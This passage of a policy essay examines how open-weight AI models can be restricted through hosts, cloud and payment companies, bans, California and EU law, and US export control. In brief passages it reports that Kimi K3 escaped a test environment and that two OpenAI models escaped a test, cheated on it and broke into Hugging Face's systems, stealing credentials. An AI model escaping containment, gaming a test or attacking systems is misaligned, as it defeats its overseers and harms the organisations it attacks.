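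Closing the busiest accounts might therefore achieve more than pursuing every original. But one of the three busiest accounts in 10a Labs' study had converted more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary, and closing it would inconvenience many people who had done nothing wrong. Others could also take over the work, since much of it is automated. And withdrawing copies does not stop people from making new ones. After a tool made it possible in late 2025 to remove safeguards with a single command, the number of new models without safeguards rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

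Counting surviving copies can't settle the disagreement. Suppose a host deletes ten models that people each downloaded 1,000 times a month, and copies of all ten survive elsewhere but get only 50 downloads a month each. Downloads have fallen by 95 per cent, and whether that counts as success depends on the harm. The drop would probably spare many people from deepfakes made on impulse by a classmate. It would do much less about a model that could help one determined person carry out a serious attack, because that person would look for a surviving copy. E, who has a business to run, would look for one too.

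To measure the effect of removing models, researchers would need to follow a fixed group of models from before their removal, alongside similar models that stayed up. They would need to record downloads, how long an ordinary user takes to find a copy, and how much abusive material appears. Existing download counts are not enough. Wang and colleagues report far more downloads per model on the archive than on Civitai, but they don't separate downloads before a removal from those after it.

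Some time after 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three busiest accounts disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 compressed models. 10a Labs writes that copies of them persist but doesn't say how many. The disappearance may be a useful test of withdrawal, because anyone with the original list could check how many of those models other accounts now offer, how quickly the replacements appeared, and whether people download them as often as before.

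## Cloud services, app stores and payment companies

Nobody can recall the copies of A's model, but D needs more than a copy to run a business. D rents a server from a cloud company, takes payment by card, and may want to offer an iPhone app. Each supplier's contract lets it stop serving D without deciding who owns the weights or whether D accepted A's licence. How much this helps A depends on what the suppliers can find out about D and whether E needs D.

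### Cloud companies

Some cloud services, such as Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, sell access to models that the cloud company chooses and runs. Others, including the one D uses, only rent out machines, on which customers run whatever they like.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists twenty controls that could apply when someone uses a model rather than when a developer trains it. Six monitor use, seven verify what a company reports about it, and seven restrict it. For fifteen of these, at least one of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already runs the basic technology commercially. All four link requests to an account and can limit access by customer and region. Anthropic's policy lets it slow down, suspend or close an account. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though customers can apply to have their content left out.

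If D had bought access to A's model through a service like these, the cloud company could have filtered E's requests or traced them afterwards. A company that only rents out machines knows much less. It knows who pays, which machines they use and for how long, and how much data goes in and out. It doesn't normally read what customers keep in memory or on disk, and some rented machines encrypt their memory so that even the cloud company can't read it. D's cloud company may therefore not know which model D is running. Ansari explains that the same protected hardware could produce a signed record of which model gave an answer, but none of the four companies offers this through its model service.

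Other researchers have proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks check their customers. Ansari thinks such checks are harder to apply to using models than to training them. Training usually involves a few large customers and long jobs, while use involves a huge number of small requests, many sent by programs. Knowing D's name also wouldn't reveal what E is doing.

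A cloud company can still act on a complaint. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, after finding calls for violence among its users' posts. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about a month before it found another host. But Parler's posts were public. Because E's requests to D are private, the people E investigates would have to discover D's involvement before they could complain to D's cloud company.

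Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty controls adequate against a user with few resources, but none adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Even if C had fine-tuned the model to remove its refusals and every other safeguard, a cloud company could still cut D off by suspending D's account.

### Which models fit on a personal computer

D needs a rented server because it has many customers. E is only one person and might manage without D, depending mainly on how much memory E's computer has. A computer has to hold all of a model's weights in memory to run it at a reasonable speed. The table shows how many gigabytes the weights alone need at three levels of compression.

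| Parameters | 16 bits per weight | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 27 billion | 54 | 27 | 13.5 |
| 70 billion (A's model) | 140 | 70 | 35 |
| 744 billion (GLM-5.2) | 1,488 | 744 | 372 |
| 2 trillion (a hypothetical model) | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

A powerful home graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, and a model needs some of that for the text it is processing. The 27-billion-parameter model fits easily at four bits per parameter. C's version of A's model is slightly too large for one card, but it would run on two, or on a desktop Mac with 64 gigabytes. E could download C's file and stop paying D, and no cloud or payment company would know. Ansari accepts that a model on a private machine has no shared monitoring, which leaves only controls on the chips.

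GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast. The four-bit version fits in the 512 gigabytes of combined memory on four of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers, which cost about $4,000 each at their 2025 launch. Buying four is expensive for a hobbyist but not for a business. A model with two trillion parameters would need 1,000 gigabytes even at four bits, about twice what those four computers hold, so most people who wanted to use it would have to rent machines or buy access from someone who did.

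Cloud companies therefore have power over the largest models but very little over a model of the size E needs. Their power also shrinks as developers make smaller models more capable, one of the trends that led Ansari to look beyond training.

### App stores

Apple's developer agreement lets the company reject an app or remove one it has already approved. Two game developers interviewed in PC Gamer's *Visa and Mastercard pressuring Itch.io and Valve does 'nothing to protect' women* complain that Apple has long banned adult games while treating books and music differently.

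Apple's reviewers can test an app and read its description, but they can't see which model runs on D's server. D could switch models the day after Apple approved the app. Reviewers would learn little more even if the app contained the weights.

D could also run a website instead of an app. In the European Union, Apple has had to allow other app stores on iPhones since 2024, and in 2025 one of them carried a pornography app that Apple objected to. If an app store refused D's app, D would lose some customers but probably wouldn't go out of business.

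### Payment companies

A card payment depends on a chain of contracts. D signs up with a payment processor such as Stripe, which works with an acquirer, a bank that accepts card payments on behalf of merchants. The acquirer has a contract with a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network can therefore impose its rules on D without dealing with D directly. Mastercard prohibits illegal transactions and any that it decides "in its sole discretion" could damage its goodwill or reflect badly on its brand.

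Payment companies see a merchant's name, website, sales and refunds. An older Mastercard bulletin, described in The Paypers' *MasterCard Reinforces Need For Compliance With Rules Prohibiting Use Of MasterCard Systems*, required banks to investigate merchants before accepting them and to check their websites regularly. But D's website advertises a text-analysis tool, and E's payment looks like any other subscription. Payment companies can best detect a business that openly sells something they object to, which is why they could put so much pressure on Civitai.

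### The removal of adult games from Steam and itch.io

In 2025 payment companies used this power over ordinary software. The dispute began with *No Mercy*, a game about rape and incest. In April its developers withdrew it from Steam, the largest shop for PC games. Itch.io, a smaller site for independent developers, banned it the same month. On 11 July Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, published a letter urging payment companies to stop serving sites that hosted such games. 404 Media reports that Steam changed its rules on 15 July and that itch.io hid all its adult games from search on 23 July.

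Steam's new rule bans content that may violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks and banks. Valve, which owns Steam, told 404 Media that losing payment methods would stop customers from buying other games on Steam too (*Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*). Valve didn't answer when 404 Media asked where developers could find these standards.

Valve approves every game before selling it on Steam, so it could pick out particular titles. In 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, Naomi Clark, chair of New York University's Game Center, says Valve removed hundreds. By contrast, anyone can publish on itch.io, which has more than two million pages. itch.io's *Update on NSFW content* (2025) explains that the company couldn't rely on developers' own labels to find the games in question, and that a small company has little ability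 to "push back". It therefore hid everything marked as adult, more than 20,000 titles according to Notebookcheck.

Many of these were lawful games that had nothing to do with the campaign. They included Christine Love's *Ladykiller in a Bind*, which had won an award in 2017, and Robert Yang's art games about gay culture. Clark says the site also hid games with no sexual content because their developers had marked them as dealing with difficult subjects. PC Gamer later corrected early reports that *Consume Me*, an award-winning game about a teenager's relationship with food, was also among them. The game had not appeared in itch.io's search results since its publication in 2018, for unrelated reasons.

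Mastercard denied in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) that it had evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and said that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve told Kotaku (2025) that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly. Valve had explained to its payment processors that it tried to distribute only legal games, but they rejected this, citing the risk to Mastercard's brand and the rule that protects it. Both accounts could be true, because a vague enough rule can make every company below Mastercard in the payment chain cautious without Mastercard evaluating any game itself.

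By 1 August itch.io was returning free adult games to its search results and looking for payment companies that would accept the paid ones (GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025)). Buyers generally kept access to games they had already bought, and itch.io advised them to download backups.

Sites that host models resemble itch.io more than Steam, because anyone can upload and the site's operators often know only what the uploader has written. A payment company that objected to some models could therefore cause a site to remove many others. But most weights are free, and itch.io restored its free games first. A site that takes no payments for its models can also keep them up as long as its other income isn't threatened.

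American politicians have since begun to discourage refusals of this kind. In August 2025 President Trump signed an order against denying people financial services because of their politics, religion or "lawful industry involvement" (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). In March 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote to PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard about reports that financial companies had refused customers for their political or religious views. A payment company that refused to serve a lawful AI business might now attract the same attention, but it would not have that worry if the state had banned the model.

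### Forbidding companies to host or use a model

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that such a ban could work. He wants the government to assess the risks of powerful models, open or closed, and thinks the assessments will have no force unless it can ban a model that fails. He doesn't want to ban open-weight models in general.

MacCarthy argues that people who wanted to use a banned model would have to get its weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on a cloud service such as Amazon's, and that American law can reach both. The model would still circulate illegally, but ordinary companies would avoid it. Critics usually object that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, so a ban would stop only law-abiding people. MacCarthy replies that the same is true of bans on guns and child pornography, which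 governments still consider worth having.

Much business use depends on companies that a government could order to stop hosting models. Open Source For You reports that Chinese models handle 45 to 46 per cent of business traffic through the marketplace OpenRouter. A ban on hosting them could interrupt much of that traffic, although US officials accept, according to the same article, that they can't realistically remove models that companies have already downloaded.

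MacCarthy is wrong, however, that people would need a large host or cloud company to share or run a model. BitTorrent users shared Meta's first LLaMA model without one, and the table above shows how many models run on private machines. His argument supports the narrower conclusion that a state could keep a banned model out of most lawful businesses.

Whether that is enough depends on the danger a ban is meant to prevent. Anthropic says that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that stopping American companies from using Chinese ones would not address its main security concerns. In PPC Land's summary, its reasoning is that people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This is a good argument if the danger is deliberate misuse. But MacCarthy also worries about accidents in ordinary use, and he cites researchers' finding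 that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment. If a model is likely to go wrong even when a careful company uses it, a ban needs to reach lawful companies.

The United States had not enacted a blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models by 28 July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). SiliconANGLE reports that officials had considered trade restrictions on the companies that make them.

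### Users who move abroad

D could respond to a ban by renting a server in a country without one. MacCarthy admits that foreign hosts and customers are the main difficulty, and hopes the United States and China will cooperate against dangerous models. He thinks China would have a reason to agree if access to the American market depended on safety rules. But *American models broke into Hugging Face* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over a year, so by agreeing China would be restricting one of its most successful exports.

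A government can also try to cut off payments to foreign hosts, as the United States did with online gambling. A 2006 law banned gambling sites from accepting payments for unlawful bets and made payment companies block those payments. PartyGaming, then the largest online poker company, left the American market at once. PokerStars stayed until 2011, when prosecutors accused its founder and others of disguising gamblers' payments as purchases of jewellery, golf balls and other goods. Similar rules would probably make a foreign service less convenient for D's customers, but they wouldn't affect anyone who downloaded a model for free.

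### Power in fewer hands

In an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), supporters of open-weight models warn that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument because it rents out the machines many people use to run open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a handful of dominant companies could gain too much influence over their own regulators.

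This objection is stronger against a ban on all Chinese models than against MacCarthy's proposal, which would let every model that passed its assessment stay on the market. But even a narrow ban would give cloud companies more power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing models themselves, would have to decide whether a fine-tuned or merged model still counted as the banned one. If they faced penalties for mistakes, they might refuse every doubtful model, much as itch.io hid every adult game.

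### Defenders who lose a tool

In July 2026 an automated attacker broke into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and spread through several groups of internal machines over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They first tried hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Brookings names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

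Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines to analyse the attack. According to Brookings, it used a compressed version from Nvidia, whose four-bit format would reduce the weights to roughly the 372 gigabytes in the table. The analysis took hours instead of days and didn't send the stolen credentials recorded in the log outside the company. Stan reports that the attackers were two closed OpenAI models that had escaped from a test and were trying to cheat on it.

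Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in telling this story. It also says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers of these models could approve security teams in advance and let them submit material that is blocked for everyone else. But the teams would still have to send stolen credentials to another company during an attack.

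A ban on GLM-5.2 would have taken this option away from Hugging Face, an American company, and would not have stopped the attack. The law could exempt security work, but an exemption that applied only during an emergency would come too late. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an attack.

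## Laws that put duties on developers and hosts

Developers, hosts and payment companies mostly decide for themselves whether to act against a model, but a legislature can take that decision away from them. Lawmakers have done this in three ways. A statute can dictate what developers put in their licences, exempt developers from some duties if they choose an open licence, or put a duty directly on the people who release or host a model, regardless of the licence.

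### Required licence terms in California

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 (SB 942) works through licences. It requires synthetic pictures, video and sound to carry a hidden mark meant to help people recognise them. The mark records the developer's name, the system's version, the time and a unique identifier.

The original law, which AGORA archives as *California AI Transparency Act (2024)* (2024), required developers to bind licensees by contract to preserve the mark, and required them to revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering a breach. This rule was in force for only about eight weeks. A second statute, AB 853, postponed its start from January to 2 August 2026, and a third, SB 1000, replaced it on 30 September. *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a June draft that would have turned the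 required contract into required licence terms. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, only requires a developer to tell licensees about their duties under the Act when it grants the licence.

The developer has no duty to monitor anyone, but if it learns that an "identifiable" licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, the developer must either terminate the licensee's authorisation or send a notice within 72 hours. A licensee who receives a notice must repair the system or stop using and sharing it, including any copies and modified versions, and must report back within 96 hours. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports that it has done neither, the developer must inform the state's Attorney General.

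A's language model produces only text, so the marking rule does not cover it, and E's files would carry no mark. Suppose A had released an image generator instead, and B deleted the marking step while fine-tuning it. A has B's name from the download page, so the 72 hours start when A learns of the deletion. C is anonymous, so A has no duty to act against C, even if C advertises the file as free of marks. D is a business with an address, but D got the file from C and may deny having had a licence from A. Whether D had one could depend on the licence's wording. Apache 2.0 grants permission directly to anyone who receives a copy, while a licence that relies on each distributor to pass it on would not have passed from C to D.

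SB 1000 made another change that may matter more than the licence clause. The Act used to apply only to developers whose systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users. It now applies to anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative system that is publicly accessible in California. B could therefore have the marking duty itself, with no need for a licence to carry it down from A. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and for these developers each day counts separately, so a month of non-compliance could cost

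30 × $5,000 = $150,000.

### Revoking a licence to something nobody owns

If nobody owns the weights, revoking a licence to them may have no effect by itself. The 2024 text partly solved this by requiring the licensee to stop after a revocation.

The 2026 text instead requires a licensee "that receives a notice" to repair the system or stop using it. If A only terminates B's authorisation, A has complied with the Act, but B could reply that it has received no notice and never needed A's authorisation anyway. If A sends a notice, B has to repair the system or stop using it whether or not anyone owns the weights. A developer that doubts its own copyright should therefore send a notice rather than terminate. B might still argue that nobody can be a "licensee" of something unowned, but a court would probably give the word its everyday meaning, since otherwise the clause would have no effect for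 most models.

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on models with widely available weights. The restrictions it discussed included government licensing of companies that get access to weights. The report recommended no restrictions for now, and advised the government to collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. A government licence wouldn't depend on who owned the weights, but it is hard to combine with open release, because anyone can download the weights without being reviewed first.

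### California's rule for sites that offer weights

AB 853 regulates hosts. From 1 January 2027, a site that lets Californians download the source code or weights of a generative system may not "knowingly make available" a system that fails to place the required marks, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). The rule covers free sites and has no minimum size, so it applies to a student's web page as well as to Hugging Face.

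This fills the largest gap in the licence clause. Hugging Face would have to remove C's unmarked image generator once it knew the marks were missing, even if nobody knew who C was. But the word "knowingly" gives hosts a reason not to test their models, although a detailed report from a user would be hard to ignore.

The rule also assumes that a set of weights either places marks or doesn't, but this can depend on the code used to run them. The original code for Stable Diffusion added its watermark in a separate step, which users could turn off by removing a line. Developers can instead train a model so that the mark is part of every picture, but later fine-tuning may weaken it. If hosts must judge the weights alone, they may have to remove a large share of existing image models. If it is enough that the accompanying code adds a mark, the rule won't stop anyone who knows how to remove that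 step.

The penalties are uncertain too. The clause that counts each day separately doesn't mention hosts, and the Act doesn't specify whether a host commits one violation per model or one per download. If people download a model 10,000 times, the penalty could be $5,000 or $50 million. A host could also argue that Section 230, the federal immunity for other people's content, prevents California from penalising it. The state would presumably reply that it is regulating the distribution of a tool, not the publication of information.

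### What an open licence earns in Europe

The European Union's AI Act rewards certain licences instead of requiring them. It puts duties on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these are normally models trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single calculations) that can generate language, images or video. Their providers must:

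- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give documentation to companies that build on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the Union, if they are based elsewhere

A provider is exempt from the two documentation duties and doesn't need a representative if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The European Commission interprets these rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines justify keeping the copyright and summary duties on the ground that an open licence reveals little about the training data.

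The exemption ends where a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a smaller model. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). If A trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A would be below the line and could benefit from an open licence. With 24 trillion tokens, it would be just above the line, with all the ordinary duties and new ones such as assessing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft.

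To qualify, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include restricting use to research or non-commercial purposes and requiring companies above a certain number of users to get an extra licence. On those examples, the Llama 4 licence does not qualify because of its threshold of 700 million monthly users, and the Kimi K3 licence does not qualify because larger hosting companies need a separate agreement. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences do qualify.

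The guidelines might also allow A's ban on secret monitoring, though the ban would disqualify the licence under the Open Source Initiative's definition. They allow "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and based on objective criteria. Privacy is a fundamental right in the EU. BLOOM's ban on interpreting medical results is harder to defend as proportionate, because it makes no exception for doctors. Developers can't be sure which safety terms are allowed, because another paragraph of the guidelines rules out all restrictions on use except those that ensure attribution and sharing on similar terms. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

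A developer can also lose the exemption by gating a release. The Commission accepts user checks for security reasons, if they don't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. But it treats requiring personal data like charging for the model, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. A developer that adds every downloader to a marketing list would therefore lose the exemption.

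A licence term that excludes the European market can affect who has duties under public law, even if it binds nobody as a contract. If a developer clearly excludes that market and another company builds the model into a product there anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. Meta's refusal to license Llama 4's multimodal models in the Union could therefore move duties from Meta to a European business that ignored the refusal.

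Qualifying for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption only spares a developer some paperwork and the need to appoint a representative, so Moonshot is unlikely to give up fees from large hosting companies to get it. The duties themselves have more force, because the European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act in August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

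### When modifying a model makes someone its provider

B also needs to know whether fine-tuning A's model brings these duties with it. The Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For A's model, the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If B updates all the weights, B would reach it only by training on about five trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens uses

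6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,

or one part in 150,000 of the original. B is nowhere near being a provider, and neither is C, who only compressed the file.

If developer A hasn't published its model's total training compute and B, the company modifying the model, can't estimate it, B must use a threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP. That is 63 times lower than the threshold based on A's real total, and B would reach it by training on about 80 billion tokens. A company that modifies a model can therefore take on duties only because the original developer kept its training figures secret.

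The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present, but Cursor's Composer 2 may do so. If the original model, Kimi K2.5, accounted for a quarter of the total computing power, as a Cursor executive estimated, Cursor's own training used three times as much as the original, or nine times the threshold. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and new data, unless the original model carried systemic risk. In that case, the modified model is presumed to carry it too, and the company must notify the Commission.

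The computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the model has become. The Commission reasonably expects that a modification above the one-third threshold will usually change the model significantly, but a small modification can do so too. Removing a model's refusals takes a single command and almost no training, so it normally falls far below the threshold. The threshold is only indicative, and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore treat someone who removes safeguards from a very powerful model as its provider, although its FAQ describes the one-third rule as the way modifiers become providers.

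### Security and product liability

The Cyber Resilience Act, one of two other European laws that treat software as a product, requires manufacturers to design connected products securely and to fix vulnerabilities for as long as they support the products. The Act set a start date of 11 September 2026 for the duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and 11 December 2027 for most of its other requirements.

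The drafters worried that these rules would overburden foundations that support open-source projects without selling them, so they created a category with lighter duties, the open-source software steward. It covers organisations other than manufacturers that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some vulnerabilities and incidents, but it can't be fined. According to the Act's recitals (the explanations before its binding articles), merely hosting software on an open repository does not count as supplying it on the market.

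A non-profit that maintains an open model might want to be a steward, but the Act's definitions are hard to apply to weights. The Act defines software as computer code, and open-source software as software whose makers share the source code openly. Weights are numbers that code uses, and A has not released its training code or data. If weights aren't software, the Act would apply to D's finished product rather than to A's file. If weights are software, A might have a manufacturer's duties without qualifying for the lighter treatment.

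The revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective products, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Suppose D's service summarises medical records and leaves out a patient's allergy, and the patient is injured. The patient could claim from D without proving carelessness, but would have to show that a defect in the service caused the injury. The "as is" statement in D's terms would not protect D, because the Directive doesn't let companies exclude this liability by contract.

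The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer had written the faulty component and given it away, the patient could still sue D, but not the volunteer, for the harm it caused. This division is sensible because D chose the component, earns money from it and can buy insurance.

The people E investigates would gain little from either law. The Directive compensates for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of private data, but not for the loss of privacy itself. It also covers only defective products, and the model was not defective because it did what E asked.

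### Bans on tools for abusive images

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. European lawmakers looked for a rule between two bans a host could adopt. A ban on models "designed to" produce abuse is easy to evade, while a ban on every model "capable of" it would force the host to remove most good image generators.

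Under its recitals, a provider can break the ban by releasing either a system intended for this purpose or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images and has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A capable image model is therefore lawful if its developer has taken proper precautions. The recitals list possible precautions, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and restricting use.

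The unmoderated image editors on Hugging Face that Stan described are a good example of where this rule would apply. Their makers could no longer defend themselves just by saying that they had built general editing tools, because the result was easy to foresee and repeat.

The rule is harder to apply to downloadable weights. Safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification". Deleting a filter that comes with a model is probably not a significant modification. Removing a model's refusals changes the weights themselves, which sounds significant, yet a beginner can now do it with one command. If a court looks at the effort involved, refusal training alone won't protect the developer of an open image model, and cleaning the training data becomes more important. If the court looks at the change to the weights, refusal training may be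 enough.

When users get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for its way of releasing the system. The recitals mention open-source releases, so the lawmakers evidently accepted that a provider can't recall copies of these. The provider could still be expected to publish a better version or stop offering the old one.

The ban also covers systems, and the AI Act generally treats a model as only one component of a system, which needs other components, such as a user interface. A person who uploads a bare adapter could therefore argue that it isn't a system. The reference to open-source releases weakens this argument but doesn't remove the doubt.

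The prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission is inviting comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. On the day the ban took effect, it sent questions under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, the services through which most people reach finished apps. It did not

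send questions to Hugging Face, where people find the underlying models.

A day later, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular of these websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a ban, but the operators had known about it since July and evidently had not left the market in advance.

In October, *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) had urged the Union to extend the ban to the misuse of open-weight models and to "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudifying tool beside a named person's portrait or biography. The researchers searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, of whom 46 were women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. For 22 members, the connection was a gateway site. Only eight were depicted in images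 still online, so the figure of 50 measures exposure to this trade more than the number of people in fake pictures.

The ban already covers part of what Shultz and colleagues want, because it forbids deployers to use a lawful system for this purpose or to get round its safeguards. But the 2024 Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons, so a teenager who makes pictures of a classmate at home is a matter for criminal law. Shultz and colleagues also want payment companies, app stores and hosts to be required to check whom they serve, which would make compulsory some of the pressure that Civitai's card processor applied by choice.

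Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted for producing child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Its definition of a generator includes information in electronic form, so prosecutors don't have to prove that an adapter is software or a complete system. Unlike the European ban on suppliers, the bill also covers a copy on someone's own computer, because possession is an offence.

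The British offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for. It covers an adapter trained on abuse images, but not a general image model that a criminal could misuse. Because the offence punishes possession, a broader definition would make criminals of millions of people who have an ordinary image generator. The offence leaves developers' safeguards to other laws. Testing those safeguards is legally risky, because producing an abuse image is a crime even in a test. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers do this work, and the European recitals also protect legitimate testing.

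Neither ban would be easy to adapt to E's conduct, because the model E uses has many legitimate purposes, whereas a nudifying tool often has one obvious purpose. A legislature could more easily forbid the covert surveillance itself.

### Commercial supply and free sharing

Most of these European laws are stricter with commercial suppliers than with people who share for free. Suppose a developer gives its weights away under Apache 2.0 and makes its money by renting out machines to run them. Users don't have to rent the machines, but the developer wouldn't have trained the model without that business.

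A qualifies for the AI Act's open-source exemption. The European Commission doesn't count optional paid services as monetisation if the model remains free and usable without them. It does count offering a model only on the provider's own paid platform, or free to academics but not to businesses. In the Cyber Resilience Act's recitals, however, an intention to monetise, for example through a platform on which the manufacturer sells other services, is a sign of commercial activity. The same release can therefore be non-commercial under the AI Act but commercial under the Cyber Resilience Act.

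| Law | A, which gives weights away to sell cloud services | C, a hobbyist who earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Exempt from some duties, below systemic risk | Normally not a provider |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably a manufacturer, if weights are software | Outside |
| Product Liability Directive | Probably covered, if weights are software | Outside |
| European ban on abusive image tools | Covered | Doubtful |
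| British offence | Covered if A made the tool for abuse | Covered if C made, adapted or kept it for abuse |
| California's hosting rule | Host must not knowingly offer an unmarked image model | The same |

The entry for C under the European ban is doubtful because the AI Act defines supply on the market as supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. This definition covers a company's free release but may not cover a hobbyist's.

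The boundary is reasonable for accidents. Volunteers would share less if they risked paying for a stranger's injury, and a business that uses their work can test it first. It works badly for tools of abuse, which do the same harm whether or not their makers earn anything. Many of the adapters that imitated real people on Civitai came from individuals, and people later shared copies for free. The British offence and California's hosting rule avoid this problem because they apply regardless of payment.

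C can also cross the boundary without changing the file. If C adds a donation button and takes in more than the work costs, with a view to profit, the Cyber Resilience Act's recitals suggest that C is engaged in commercial activity. C could then have a manufacturer's duties for the same 35 gigabytes that C previously shared as a hobby.

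## Export control and the exclusion for published software

American export control applies to gifts as well as sales, unlike many of the European duties, which depend on whether someone supplies a model commercially. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use something. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Exporters can send most ordinary software to most countries without a licence.

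### When sharing software is an export

Sending a program abroad is an export, whether on a disk or by email. If an engineer at A's California office shows controlled source code to a colleague who is an Indian citizen, the regulations also treat this as an export to India, because the colleague could take the knowledge home. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to colleagues who are permanent residents or refugees. The rule covers technology and source code but not compiled code, which reveals little about how a program works.

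Hosted software is harder to classify. When a customer in Delhi uses a model on a server in California, the customer sends a question and receives an answer, but the weights stay in California. From 2009, the US Commerce Department advised cloud companies that providing computing power to foreign customers was not in itself an export.

### The published exclusion

Open-source programmers can mostly ignore export controls. *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR) excludes unclassified technology or software from the regulations once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on a public website is enough, and the publisher doesn't have to check who downloads it.

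If A puts its weights on an open page under the MIT licence, they easily qualify for the published-software exclusion. A gated release that forbids recipients to share the file probably doesn't. A's ban on secret monitoring shouldn't disqualify the weights, because it restricts use rather than dissemination. It is less certain whether models under licences like Llama's qualify, because people can redistribute them only on Meta's terms. A developer that tightens its licence to keep control of a model may therefore bring the file back under export control.

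The exclusion for published software has two exceptions, one for certain encryption software and one for gun files. The gun exception covers files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm or its frame. Commerce adopted it in 2020, after years of litigation over a Texas company's plans to publish designs for printable guns. It is the closest model for a rule on weights, because it applies to a file that a machine can use directly. Commerce could write a similar exception for weights without new legislation, though publishers would probably challenge it as a restriction on speech.

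### How encryption source code became publishable

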